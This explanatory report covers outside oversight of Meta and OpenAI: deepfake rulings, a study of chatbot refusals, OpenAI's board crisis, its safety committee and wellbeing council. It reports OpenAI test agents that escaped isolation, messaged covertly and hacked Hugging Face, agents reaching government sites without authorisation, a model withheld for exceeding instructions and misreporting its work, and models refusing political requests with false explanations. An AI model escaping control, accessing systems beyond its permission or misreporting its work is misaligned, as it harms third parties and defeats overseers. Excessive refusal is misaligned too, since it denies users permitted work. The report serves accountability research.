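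On 15 June 2025, two days into a 12-day war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page posing as a news source posted a video of wrecked buildings in the Israeli city of Haifa. The video was fake, and very similar to one that fact-checkers at Agence France-Presse had identified as AI-generated. It received more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it, but Meta did not review it. After the board took the case, Meta maintained that the video did not need to be removed, because it did not directly contribute to a risk of imminent physical harm, and that it did not need a label.

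Board members asked Meta about the accounts linked to the page that posted the video. The page was run from the Philippines and was eligible to earn money through a Meta programme. Meta investigated only after these questions, then disabled three accounts for inauthentic behaviour and removed the page, along with the video. The Oversight Board's *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*, published in March 2026, ruled that Meta should have applied its "High Risk AI" label. By then the post was gone and the war had been over for about nine months, so the binding order mattered mainly for any remaining copies and achieved less than the members' questions.

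The board made seven recommendations with its decision. It wanted a separate set of rules for AI-generated content and far more frequent use of the high-risk label. Meta applied even its ordinary AI label to video only when the person posting it disclosed using AI or when staff escalated the case to a policy team, and members thought this process could not work at the scale of a war. They also asked Meta to attach information about origin to everything its own AI tools produce, using the C2PA industry standard, after reports that it did so only some of the time.

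In June 2026 the board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a sexualised video impersonating a woman who was not a public figure. On 17 September it ruled on two more fakes. Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026) describes one that appeared to show a British Labour politician saying that refugees were welcome even if they committed rape. The other was a news interview with a young Muslim health campaigner, altered to show her giving diet advice while eating junk food. Meta had left the altered interview up because its rule against "unwanted manipulated imagery" did not cover inventing a person's actions. The board had objected to much the same gap in a different rule two and a half years earlier.

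Board members called Meta's rules on deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate". In *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*, Bell (2026) writes that they asked Meta to prioritize AI content when users report it, and that Meta had so far changed little about its labels. Meta agreed to remove the campaigner's video and said it would review the recommendations.

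The board's record is mixed. It probably sped up and shaped the labels Meta introduced in 2024, although Meta had other reasons to introduce them in an election year. After that, members got the results they wanted on individual posts but kept raising the same fault in the system. Meta's duty to respond is useful because it lets the public see this repetition, but Meta can keep responding for years without fixing the fault.

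### Testing other companies' models

In July 2026 the board published research on AI systems, most of which Meta had not made. Members wanted to know whether language models reflect national laws against criticising rulers, even for users in countries without such laws. The study grew out of the board's cases on government pressure on social media.

The researchers sent the same seven requests to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in March 2026. Two requests were for critical material: a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. Three were for a yes-or-no opinion on whether a leader or institution had done a good job, deserved support or deserved protest. The last two were for an argument justifying violence against the leader or institution and a limerick depicting that violence.

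The requests covered ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States either lack such laws or hardly enforce them. Each place had four targets, such as a named leader or the government in general, and the researchers repeated every request five times. Technical failures reduced the expected 14,000 responses to 13,524. All the requests were in English and came from an Australian internet address. Software sorted the answers into refusals and compliance, and its labels matched those of human reviewers on 97% of a test sample. A neutral or flattering flyer counted as a refusal.

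| Request | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Critical flyer or limerick | 14% | 34% |
| Political opinion | 41% | 41% |
| Material justifying or depicting violence | 94% | 92% |

Only the gap for flyers and limericks was statistically significant, and it varied widely between models. xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused none of these requests. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused none for the permissive places and 30% for the restrictive ones, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% and 59%. Some of the explanations for refusing were clearly false. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to make a flyer against President Erdogan of Turkey, saying it made none about any political figure, regardless of country, yet it produced all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles.

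When models gave opinions, they were more likely to say that users should support the permissive governments, and less likely to say there were good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones. The answers about protest often reflected caution. Of the 232 that advised against it in restrictive places, 57% mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 12% of the 145 for permissive places.

The Oversight Board concluded that models may be applying repressive countries' speech rules to users elsewhere, and gave the example of demonstrators in Brisbane who want a flyer about China. Its test did not quite match that example, because the flyer request began by stating that there was a protest in the country concerned and did not indicate that the user was in Australia. A model trained to avoid endangering people could refuse simply because protesting is dangerous in countries that punish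 criticism. Taiwan has permissive speech laws but had the fifth-highest refusal rate, and Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about it, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. These refusals look more like wariness of a disputed subject than deference to local law.

The board acknowledged most of the limits of its tests. It tested underlying models through cloud services, not the chatbots that people use, it used few prompts, and it could not tell whether the cause was training data, later tuning or deliberate restrictions. The figures for individual models are also inconsistent. According to the text, Google's Gemini 3 Flash refused no requests for critical material, but a table in the same document shows it refusing a quarter of those about Taiwan. The text and table match only if the labels of the Google and DeepSeek models are swapped in one of the two places, along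 with those of the two OpenAI models. This does not affect the overall result, but it makes the figures unreliable for ranking those six models.

The board had no authority over any of the companies in this research, and its power over Meta is limited to posts and policies on Meta's platforms. It commissioned a review from an advisory firm, Duco Advisors, and said Meta had played no part in it. It then asked AI companies to disclose government requests that affect their models' answers, and to tell users when a model refuses a request because of a legal restriction. None of them had to reply. Tang (2026) reported in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* that the Associated Press wrote to several of the companies and received no immediate response. According to Bell (2026), in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*,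 no other company had publicly shown interest in working with the board.

Outside commentators responded fairly favorably. In *Chilling Political Dissent*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Calvert (2026) wrote that the findings deserved serious attention from defenders of free speech, but stressed that their cause remained unknown. Tang compared them with a study by American academics that asked models questions in several languages. When asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT replied that it is not generally considered one, but when asked in Chinese, it replied that the answer depended on the definition. The board tested models only in English, so it could not detect such differences and may have understated the problem for many users. Neither Tang nor Calvert, writing three weeks later, reported that any company had changed a model in response.

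### Dependence on Meta

In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced the largest change to the company's content rules since the board's creation, which Meta had decided on without the board. Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States in favour of "community notes" written by users. It also dropped bans on calling gay people mentally ill and calling women household objects, and stopped scanning for less severe violations. Zuckerberg said the old approach had produced too many mistakes and too much censorship, but the company gave no data on error rates, according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025).

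The board replied in April 2025 through a set of case decisions. It rebuked Meta for acting "hastily" and made 17 recommendations about the overhaul. In one, it asked Meta to keep comparing the speed, accuracy and volume of community notes with those of fact-checking, and to publish the results. At the end of the year Meta was still assessing whether this was feasible. But that autumn Meta asked the board for an advisory opinion on extending community notes beyond the United States, so members, who had no say in the original decision, could influence the expansion.

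The trust, an arrangement that Schuett and colleagues had recommended, protected the board less than it seemed to, because Meta could still decline to add money. In 2024 Meta committed at least $30 million a year for three years. According to Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*, by April 2026 Meta had cut the board's funding significantly, signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028, and told members it might stop paying after that. Staff were expecting another round of layoffs. Meta was also referring fewer cases and policy questions to the board, which it could do without breaking any promise.

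Members had been hoping to extend the board's work to other companies. The board had taken steps towards this, but Meta had so far declined to move forward, according to GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI*, a summary of Engadget's reporting. Only weeks earlier, Turner, speaking for Meta, had described the board as increasingly ready to serve the whole industry. A source told Engadget that Meta had paid only half of a smaller instalment set aside for 2028, while a Meta spokesperson said that "nothing has changed" (Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet*).

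On 28 May 2026 the board announced that Meta would add $13 million to the trust to secure the board's operations through 2028 (CNA). Because the money is a top-up, the board's yearly budget cannot be calculated from it. Co-chair Paolo Carozza said Meta had also renewed its commitment to refer difficult cases and respond to recommendations (Carozza, in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*).

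The threat does not seem to have made members more polite. Their harshest words about deepfakes came four months after the new funding. Meta had also let them review, for the first time, how it disables whole accounts. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026) reports that in June they said the process raised "serious questions" about fairness. But no one can know which cases a larger staff would have taken up, or what members will feel able to say as 2028 approaches.

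### Proposals for AI companies

Several members argue that AI companies should set up similar boards before a disaster forces them to. Yoshino and Lemos think legislation is necessary but too slow to keep up with the technology. They want a body that can bind the company on specific decisions and require it to reply publicly to everything else the body recommends. The body should publish its reasoning and apply standards that the company cannot rewrite for its own convenience, such as international human rights law. Its funding should be irrevocable, and its members should come from around the world, serve fixed and staggered terms, and be removable only for cause. They contrast this with Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which they call innovative but almost completely opaque.

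Their colleague Suzanne Nossel focuses on users. In January 2026 Anthropic published a "constitution", a statement of the values it wants its model Claude to have. In *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, Nossel objects that it gives people no way to contest a harmful answer or an unexplained refusal, and provides no outsider to judge whether Anthropic follows it. She suggests giving Claude's users notice, explanations, a way to appeal and independent review. She concedes that the Oversight Board is "imperfect" and its powers "sharply limited", but argues that calling it toothless only strengthens the case for real recourse.

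These proposals come from board members whose institution needs new work and whose current funder is losing interest. They may still be right, and some draw on the members' own difficult experience. But the members' demand for funding that a company cannot take back would not have prevented Meta's cuts. An AI company would also have to commit in advance to a budget for many years, or share the cost with competitors so that no single company could cut off the body's funding.

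Critics doubt that Meta's board works well enough to copy. Platformer's *Oversight Board*, a collection of its coverage, says that after five years "few are satisfied with the result", and another article describes the board's influence as waning. The board itself admitted to frustrations in its five-year report, according to Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*. Much in the cases above supports this view. Two hundred decisions in over five years is a tiny number for platforms with billions of users, the Haifa ruling came long after the war, and in 2025 Meta replaced much of the policy that members had spent years refining.

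The members' best answer is that the board did things Axon's could not. It has survived despite repeatedly attacking the company that pays for it in public, and Meta has honoured its decisions on individual posts. Published reasons also let outsiders see when Meta ignores the same advice twice. For an AI company, though, the hard part is deciding what a board's binding power should cover. Meta can restore a wrongly deleted post months later. An AI company could just as easily obey an order to correct one bad chatbot answer, but this would leave the model unchanged. Yoshino and Lemos want oversight before a catastrophe, but they do not say whether the body they propose could stop a release, which is when Schuett and colleagues thought intervention mattered so much.

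## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release. Its members are directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. None of them works for OpenAI, but unlike Axon's outside advisers, they owe legal duties to the nonprofit's mission. The board created the committee in May 2024. Six months earlier, the board had used a much greater power when it dismissed the chief executive, but he returned within days.

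### The dismissal of 2023

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit replaced the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. It did not need the consent of investors or staff. Three of the four directors behind the decision came from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology executive. The fourth was Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist.

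Several of them later explained their actions under oath in Musk v. Altman, a lawsuit in which co-founder Elon Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its charitable purpose. The case went to trial in California in the spring of 2026. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media* reports Toner's testimony that the board found out about the launch that way. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board hearing little. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, reported Toner's conclusion that Altman was "not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role".

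McCauley described a "toxic culture of lying" (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*). She also said the board had not heard about possible conflicts of interest (TechCrunch, *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*). Shivon Zilis, who had left the board before Altman's dismissal, gave the same account of the ChatGPT launch as Toner and McCauley (California Insider, *Musk companion, former OpenAI board member Shivon Zilis testifies in OpenAI trial*). Toner and McCauley were defending their decision to dismiss Altman, and Zilis has children with Musk, but their agreement about the launch makes the account hard to doubt.

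The outside directors needed an insider to document their suspicions. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever recalls that either D'Angelo or all three outside directors asked him to collect supporting screenshots. He put these into a document and, on its first page, accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying.

Altman disputed this account, telling the jury there had been "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" but that he was "not trying to deceive the board", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Musk's lawyer pressed him on his stake of about a third in Helion Energy, a nuclear company due to supply OpenAI's data centres. Altman said he stayed out of decisions on deals between OpenAI and companies he had invested in. He also said he had never received money from OpenAI's startup fund, which he had controlled temporarily for tax reasons.

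Field and Lopatto (2026) also reported Altman's account of the dismissal. The directors told him only that he had not been consistently candid, and would not explain further. He warned them that announcing it in a blog post would cause chaos, and they replied that it was too late to stop. Staff began to quit, Altman considered joining Microsoft, and board members soon began discussing his return with him. Toner and McCauley lost their seats after he came back, while D'Angelo kept his.

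The directors had the formal power to remove Altman, but they could not run the company without its staff, so the employees' threat to leave, which Hirschman calls exit, overrode the directors' vote. The directors' refusal to give reasons probably weakened their position further, since it left sympathetic employees with little to defend. The members of Axon's ethics board, by contrast, had published their reasoning for several years before they resigned.

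The directors may still have been right to act. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit law, testified that a board should fire a chief executive who is not advancing the mission, according to Piedmont Exedra. Musk's lawyer asked him to suppose that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said that it needed none. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct. The court never decided whether Altman had done this. On 18 May an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*.

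### A committee that first included Altman

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, as did Jan Leike, another leader of its safety work. Leike accused the company of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products", according to Fortune (2024). Later that month the board formed the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI (2024) announced that its first members were the directors Bret Taylor, D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman, and that they had 90 days to make recommendations to the full board. The committee had only advisory power at this stage, and Altman's membership meant that he would help review his own decisions.

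In September, Altman left the committee, and OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* described it as an independent oversight committee with a new chair, Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. D'Angelo and Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony, stayed on. The fourth member was Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command. Management would brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases.

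### The memorandum with California

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, so that it could raise money more easily. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could have opposed the plan but agreed not to in return for about twenty commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, sets out several that concern the committee.

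Clause 9 keeps the committee in the nonprofit, outside the company. The committee can review safety and security practices in "model development and deployment". The company must sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security, and the attorney general receives a copy.

Clause 11 lets the committee require the company to reduce a risk, if necessary by halting a model's release, even when the model is within the applicable risk thresholds. OpenAI sets such thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Without Clause 11, management could answer any objection by showing that the model had passed the company's own tests.

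Under clause 10, the committee's chair must be a director of the nonprofit and cannot be a director of the company. The chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He also receives the information the company's directors regularly get, and anything else they get about safety and security.

Under Clause 8, the company's directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues, and may not weigh "the pecuniary interests of stockholders". The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The same rule covers decisions by the committee's members. By contrast, directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation have to balance its public purpose against shareholders' interests.

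Clause 13 requires the company to supply the nonprofit with the staff, technology and services it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

On paper, this mandate is stronger than those Axon and Meta gave, and California can enforce it. Disputes over the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. But OpenAI can materially change the committee's authority without California's consent, as long as it gives the state advance notice.

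Outsiders also cannot read the committee's full mandate, because its detailed powers are in a board resolution of 15 September 2024 that OpenAI has not published. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and staff of two advocacy groups, called approval rights over safety the most important improvement on OpenAI's original plan, but objected that unpublished documents define them. The memorandum gives the committee oversight of development as well as deployment, but the only thing it expressly allows the committee to halt is a release. It leaves open whether the approval right extends to a training run or an internal test, which depends on how the contract defines "safety and security".

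The campaigners also worried that a financial incentive could bias the committee towards speed. The nonprofit held about 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, and would receive more shares if the company's value rose at least tenfold within 15 years. Clause 8 forbids members to consider such a gain, but a legal duty about motives is hard to enforce. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* therefore asked the attorneys general to require written records of the committee's reasoning, made at the time of each important decision.

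### Two formal requests for delay

In November 2025, Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could ask OpenAI to delay a release until it had dealt with certain risks. He at first declined to say whether the committee had ever done so, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*. He said the agreements with the states largely confirmed powers the committee already had. He also considered users' mental health part of its work, although OpenAI has a separate Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, which can only advise.

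Six months later, Kolter testified under oath that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the 12 May trial transcript quoted in Not For Private Gain (2026). He added that on many other occasions its requests for information or more data before a final review "wound up actually causing a delay". He said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

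Kolter's sworn testimony is the best public evidence that the committee does more than approve what management puts in front of it, and he is the person most likely to know. But he did not say which models were delayed, for how long, or what the company changed as a result. His description could fit a three-day delay over a missing table of results or a two-month delay over a dangerous flaw. OpenAI also had an interest in showing the jury that its nonprofit still exercised control.

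His account of the informal delays may be the more useful part for other boards. When a committee has to approve a release, a member's question delays the company until someone answers it. Axon's members could ask equally good questions, but the company did not have to wait for the answers. The lack of pushback might mean that management respects the committee, or only that the committee's requests have so far been easy to meet.

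### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in the attack. They copied private code and stole internal credentials. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and reported it to the police. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

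Not For Private Gain's chronology includes several points when staff could have alerted the committee. In May a team noticed agents using an improvised message board but did not understand what it meant. On 27 June staff connected suspicious activity to a test of the models' hacking abilities, and advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI fixed the fault and resumed the tests three days later. One employee said that related incidents had "been happening for a while".

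Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about any of this before the attack. OpenAI has said the committee would oversee its investigation, and no other role for the committee is publicly known. Kolter had made no public comment on the incidents by early September, and OpenAI did not respond when TechCrunch asked for his view, according to Cadena 3's *OpenAI incorpora a un destacado investigador crítico de la IA*. The published details came largely from OpenAI's technical report and an investigation by two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research.

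If the committee did not know, the memorandum may help explain why. Clause 10 entitles the chair to the safety information that the company's directors receive, but this does not help him if employees fail to recognise a warning sign or if management tells neither board. The committee could have used clause 13 to request staff or technical access of its own, but only if it had thought to look. The 2023 board had a similar problem with the launch of ChatGPT, as did Meta's board with cross-check, because members with binding power still needed someone to tell them that there was a decision to make.

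The incident also began before release, the stage at which the committee's power is clearest. The agents were still in training and testing, so blocking a release would not have contained them. The committee could have set conditions on such tests only if it had been overseeing development closely. That is a much larger job than reviewing a finished model, and part-time directors would struggle to do it without staff.

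In response, OpenAI paused training for two weeks and introduced more monitoring of models by other models, which it expected to add an average of 20% to the computing needed for some parts of training, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company said the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had shown how urgent they were.

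On 7 August OpenAI slowed work on Astra, a model not involved in the incident, because it could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's written policy, the Preparedness Framework, required the slowdown. It could therefore have happened without any intervention by the committee.

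OpenAI released Astra in early September. Because the committee has the last word on releases, it presumably approved the model, but the public does not know what it asked for first. It also had little written policy to apply. The existing Preparedness Framework did not specify safeguards for a model that reached the critical level. OpenAI had said it would update the framework before any model reached that level, and in August it promised to make the update, but it had not done so by the beginning of September. The critics accused the company of improvising. A committee that can overrule the framework's thresholds can still act without a written standard, but it has to set one itself while the company waits to release its product.

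### Staff, overlapping directors and secrecy

Three of the complaints in Not For Private Gain concern the committee directly, and the first is about staff. The campaigners found no public evidence that the nonprofit had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants. One of the campaigners, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter in 2025, particularly if the committee could hire staff.

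At the trial, Altman said the nonprofit had long had no full-time employees because its wealth was in shares it could not readily sell, the Daily Journal reported. That may explain why it made few grants. It is a weaker explanation for a lack of oversight staff since October 2025, because the company now has to provide people free of charge. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and the company was the part that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about safety research, so he may not have been describing oversight. The agreement on staff and services is not public, and company employees may be helping the committee without outsiders knowing.

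In early September 2026, all of the nonprofit's ten directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board. As directors of the nonprofit, they could be asked to restrain a plan they had supported as directors of the company. The overlap also makes the nonprofit's power to appoint and dismiss the company's directors a weaker check. OpenAI has promised annual training on how to keep the two roles apart.

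Altman was the only director employed by OpenAI, but the campaigners counted six of the ten directors, including him, as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Another of the six is D'Angelo, who was among the four committee members named in 2024. Quora's chatbot service, Poe, is a major customer of OpenAI. Two new directors, who joined both boards in July 2026, run a bank and a financial company that also buy OpenAI's services. The memorandum lets the company's board decide whether such a relationship compromises a director's independence. These ties don't show that any member voted for commercial reasons, but they make the committee's secrecy harder to defend, because outsiders cannot check its reasoning against its members' interests.

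The campaigners asked OpenAI to publish the resolution and the contract behind the committee's powers, and to say when the committee had used them. They also asked how management had kept the committee informed of the incidents that preceded the attack. The company could probably answer most of these questions without revealing technical secrets. It can reasonably keep the details of a vulnerability confidential, but that does not justify keeping the scope of an approval right secret.

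### Paul Christiano's appointment

The memorandum gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI met the deadline several weeks early, on 9 September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He also joined the committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board.

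When he accepted the seat, Christiano wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, but stressed that these estimates were subjective. He joined because he thought OpenAI could significantly reduce the danger if it rose to the occasion. Coxon left Anthropic the same day because of a very similar fear.

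His arrival addresses two of the complaints, because the committee gained deep technical knowledge of how models can go wrong and one more member who has no vote on the company's board. He had also put his disagreement in writing at the outset, which makes it harder for OpenAI to present his membership as approval. He said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". But he did not say what would make him leave or promise to report publicly on what he found, and because the committee's work is confidential, it gives outsiders very little to judge by that standard.

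The appointment reduced the help Christiano could give the US government in examining AI companies. He is a senior adviser at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. He kept that post but agreed to withdraw from all the center's work on OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

OpenAI's other commitment due at about the same time was to report publicly, at least once a year, on progress towards its mission. It had not published a report by early September. The memorandum does not require the report to discuss the committee, so even one published on time could leave out the two delays and the Hugging Face incident. The campaigners listed eight subjects they wanted the report to cover, four of them about the committee's powers, its resources, and what it knew and did.

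### The withheld model

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits of its instructions and for reporting its work accurately to users. The model was less likely than earlier ones to give up on difficult tasks, but the company had to balance persistence against unauthorised behaviour, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

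The public evidence suggests that this decision came from the staff, although clause 11 allows the committee to make decisions of this kind. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* attributes the delay to concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised, and neither news report mentions the committee. The committee may still have played a part. Kolter's testimony suggests that some delays begin with a question before the final review, which would never appear in a press statement. Staff may also hold a model back because they expect the committee to reject it.

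OpenAI was under other pressures that week. It had just paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had visited government websites without authorisation. Altman and other executives were calling for the industry to slow down, and AI companies were due to meet President Trump the next day. Withholding the model was a commercial sacrifice, but nobody outside the company can say how much the board's oversight contributed to that decision.

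### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who had negotiated the memorandum, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. He alleged that the company knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about its security. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

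Bonta blamed "an internal culture at OpenAI" that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and said the attack was one of 80 known incidents. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports his allegation that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, while assuring the public that it constantly supervised its tests. He also complained that OpenAI's lack of transparency made it impossible to know the full extent of its violations. The complaint is striking because his memorandum entitles him to quarterly meetings with senior executives and timely information about the company's operations.

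OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab had found. Its spokesperson said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the incident, including by publishing technical and independent reports. This defence has some merit. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and OpenAI published a good deal about its own failure, though much less about what its directors knew.

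The two press accounts say Bonta accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking California's unfair competition law. Neither mentions the committee or reports a claim that OpenAI broke the memorandum. Bonta may have found the general laws easier to use because they let him sue over harm to the public without proving what the directors considered. The case is still a warning to the committee's members that a state may not wait for them to act.

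On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, including METR, would work inside the company to examine its models, safeguards and monitoring. If these organisations can report directly to the committee, they could give it information that does not depend on management. The organisations might also hear from employees, some of whom may be warier of raising concerns since OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October. If the lawsuit proceeds, Bonta's lawyers can demand internal documents, which may show for the first time what anyone told the committee before July.

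## OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI

OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI advises the company in private and cannot halt a release, as another OpenAI committee can. In January 2026 its members unanimously objected to a plan to let ChatGPT hold erotic conversations with adults. OpenAI intended to go ahead anyway. The objection reached the press in March, and ten days later the company confirmed that it had put the plan on hold indefinitely.

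### Eight advisers

OpenAI first described the council in September 2025. It would advise on "product, research, and policy decisions", while the company stayed accountable for its own choices. On 14 October OpenAI introduced eight members, all of whom it had chosen itself. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* lists them:

- David Bickham of Boston Children's Hospital, who studies how social media affects young people
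- Mathilde Cerioli, a cognitive neuroscientist at the nonprofit everyone.AI
- Munmun De Choudhury, a computing professor at Georgia Tech
- Tracy Dennis-Tiwary, a psychologist at Hunter College
- Sara Johansen of Stanford University
- David Mohr of Northwestern University, who studies technology for treating depression and anxiety
- Andrew Przybylski, an Oxford professor who studies video games and social media
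- Robert Ross, a former paediatrician who had run a large health foundation

According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), council members would advise, ask questions and help define healthy interactions with AI, and would have regular check-ins and recurring meetings with staff. OpenAI added, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." This spares members some of the blame for a bad product, but it also leaves every decision to the company. OpenAI did not say that members could publish their advice or that the company had to answer it.

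OpenAI did not say whether it paid the council's members, whereas Axon's board published its members' fees. On his page at the Oxford Internet Institute's *Programme on Adolescent Well-Being in the Digital Age*, Przybylski discloses his seats on this council and on a Google advisory group, and says he gives any profits to charity.

OpenAI had pressing reasons to seek such advice. The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, was suing the company, alleging that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him more than 200 times, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). In September, the US Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into how companion chatbots affect children and teenagers, and OpenAI was one of the companies it questioned.

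Critics noticed that the council did not include a specialist in suicide prevention. ICT&health's *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT* reported that the council's first meeting dealt mainly with the possible benefits of AI for mental health. OpenAI also gets clinical advice from a separate network of more than 260 doctors, but leaving such a specialist off the council was still odd because the best-known case against the company involved a suicide.

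### Erotica on the same day

Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, Altman wrote on X that ChatGPT would offer "erotica for verified adults" from December, as 404 Media's *ChatGPT’s Hail Mary* reported. He said OpenAI could safely relax its restrictions because it had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". Mental health was the council's subject, and its members had only just begun meeting the company's teams.

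Altman had not warned his employees about the post either, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, a summary of the Wall Street Journal's later investigation. If his staff did not know, he probably had not consulted the council.

The plan quickly drew criticism from the billionaire Mark Cuban and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group. Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the policy to age limits on films (Fortune, 2025). He promised that OpenAI would still protect younger users and respond to people in a mental health crisis. So he and the council disagreed partly about whether OpenAI could keep those promises, and only partly about how much freedom adults should have.

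### The objection in January

OpenAI missed the December date for launching adult mode and moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. In December, Altman declared a "code red" in an internal memo and told teams to focus on improving the core of ChatGPT through that quarter, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Pushes Back ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout*.

In January, OpenAI briefed the council on the feature, which it called adult mode. The Journal reported that the members unanimously opposed it because they thought erotic conversations could make people unhealthily dependent on ChatGPT and expected minors to get around any age barrier. One member cited users who had taken their own lives after becoming attached to the chatbot, and said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

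The unanimity is informative because the council was not hostile to technology. Przybylski has spent years disputing claims that screens and social media are ruining young people's mental health, and Dennis-Tiwary designs digital games to improve it.

The second objection concerned how often OpenAI would mistake minors for adults. The company planned to use software that estimates users' ages from their behaviour, rather than check everyone's identity documents. At one point the software mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. About 100 million under-18s were using ChatGPT every week, so that error rate would have let through about 12 million of them, although not all would have looked for erotica. OpenAI could have reduced that number by treating more doubtful cases as minors, but that would have shut out more adults.

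OpenAI told the Journal that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. This was a reasonable defence of the engineering, but it did not address the council members' objection that the feature was too risky to depend on an imperfect safeguard.

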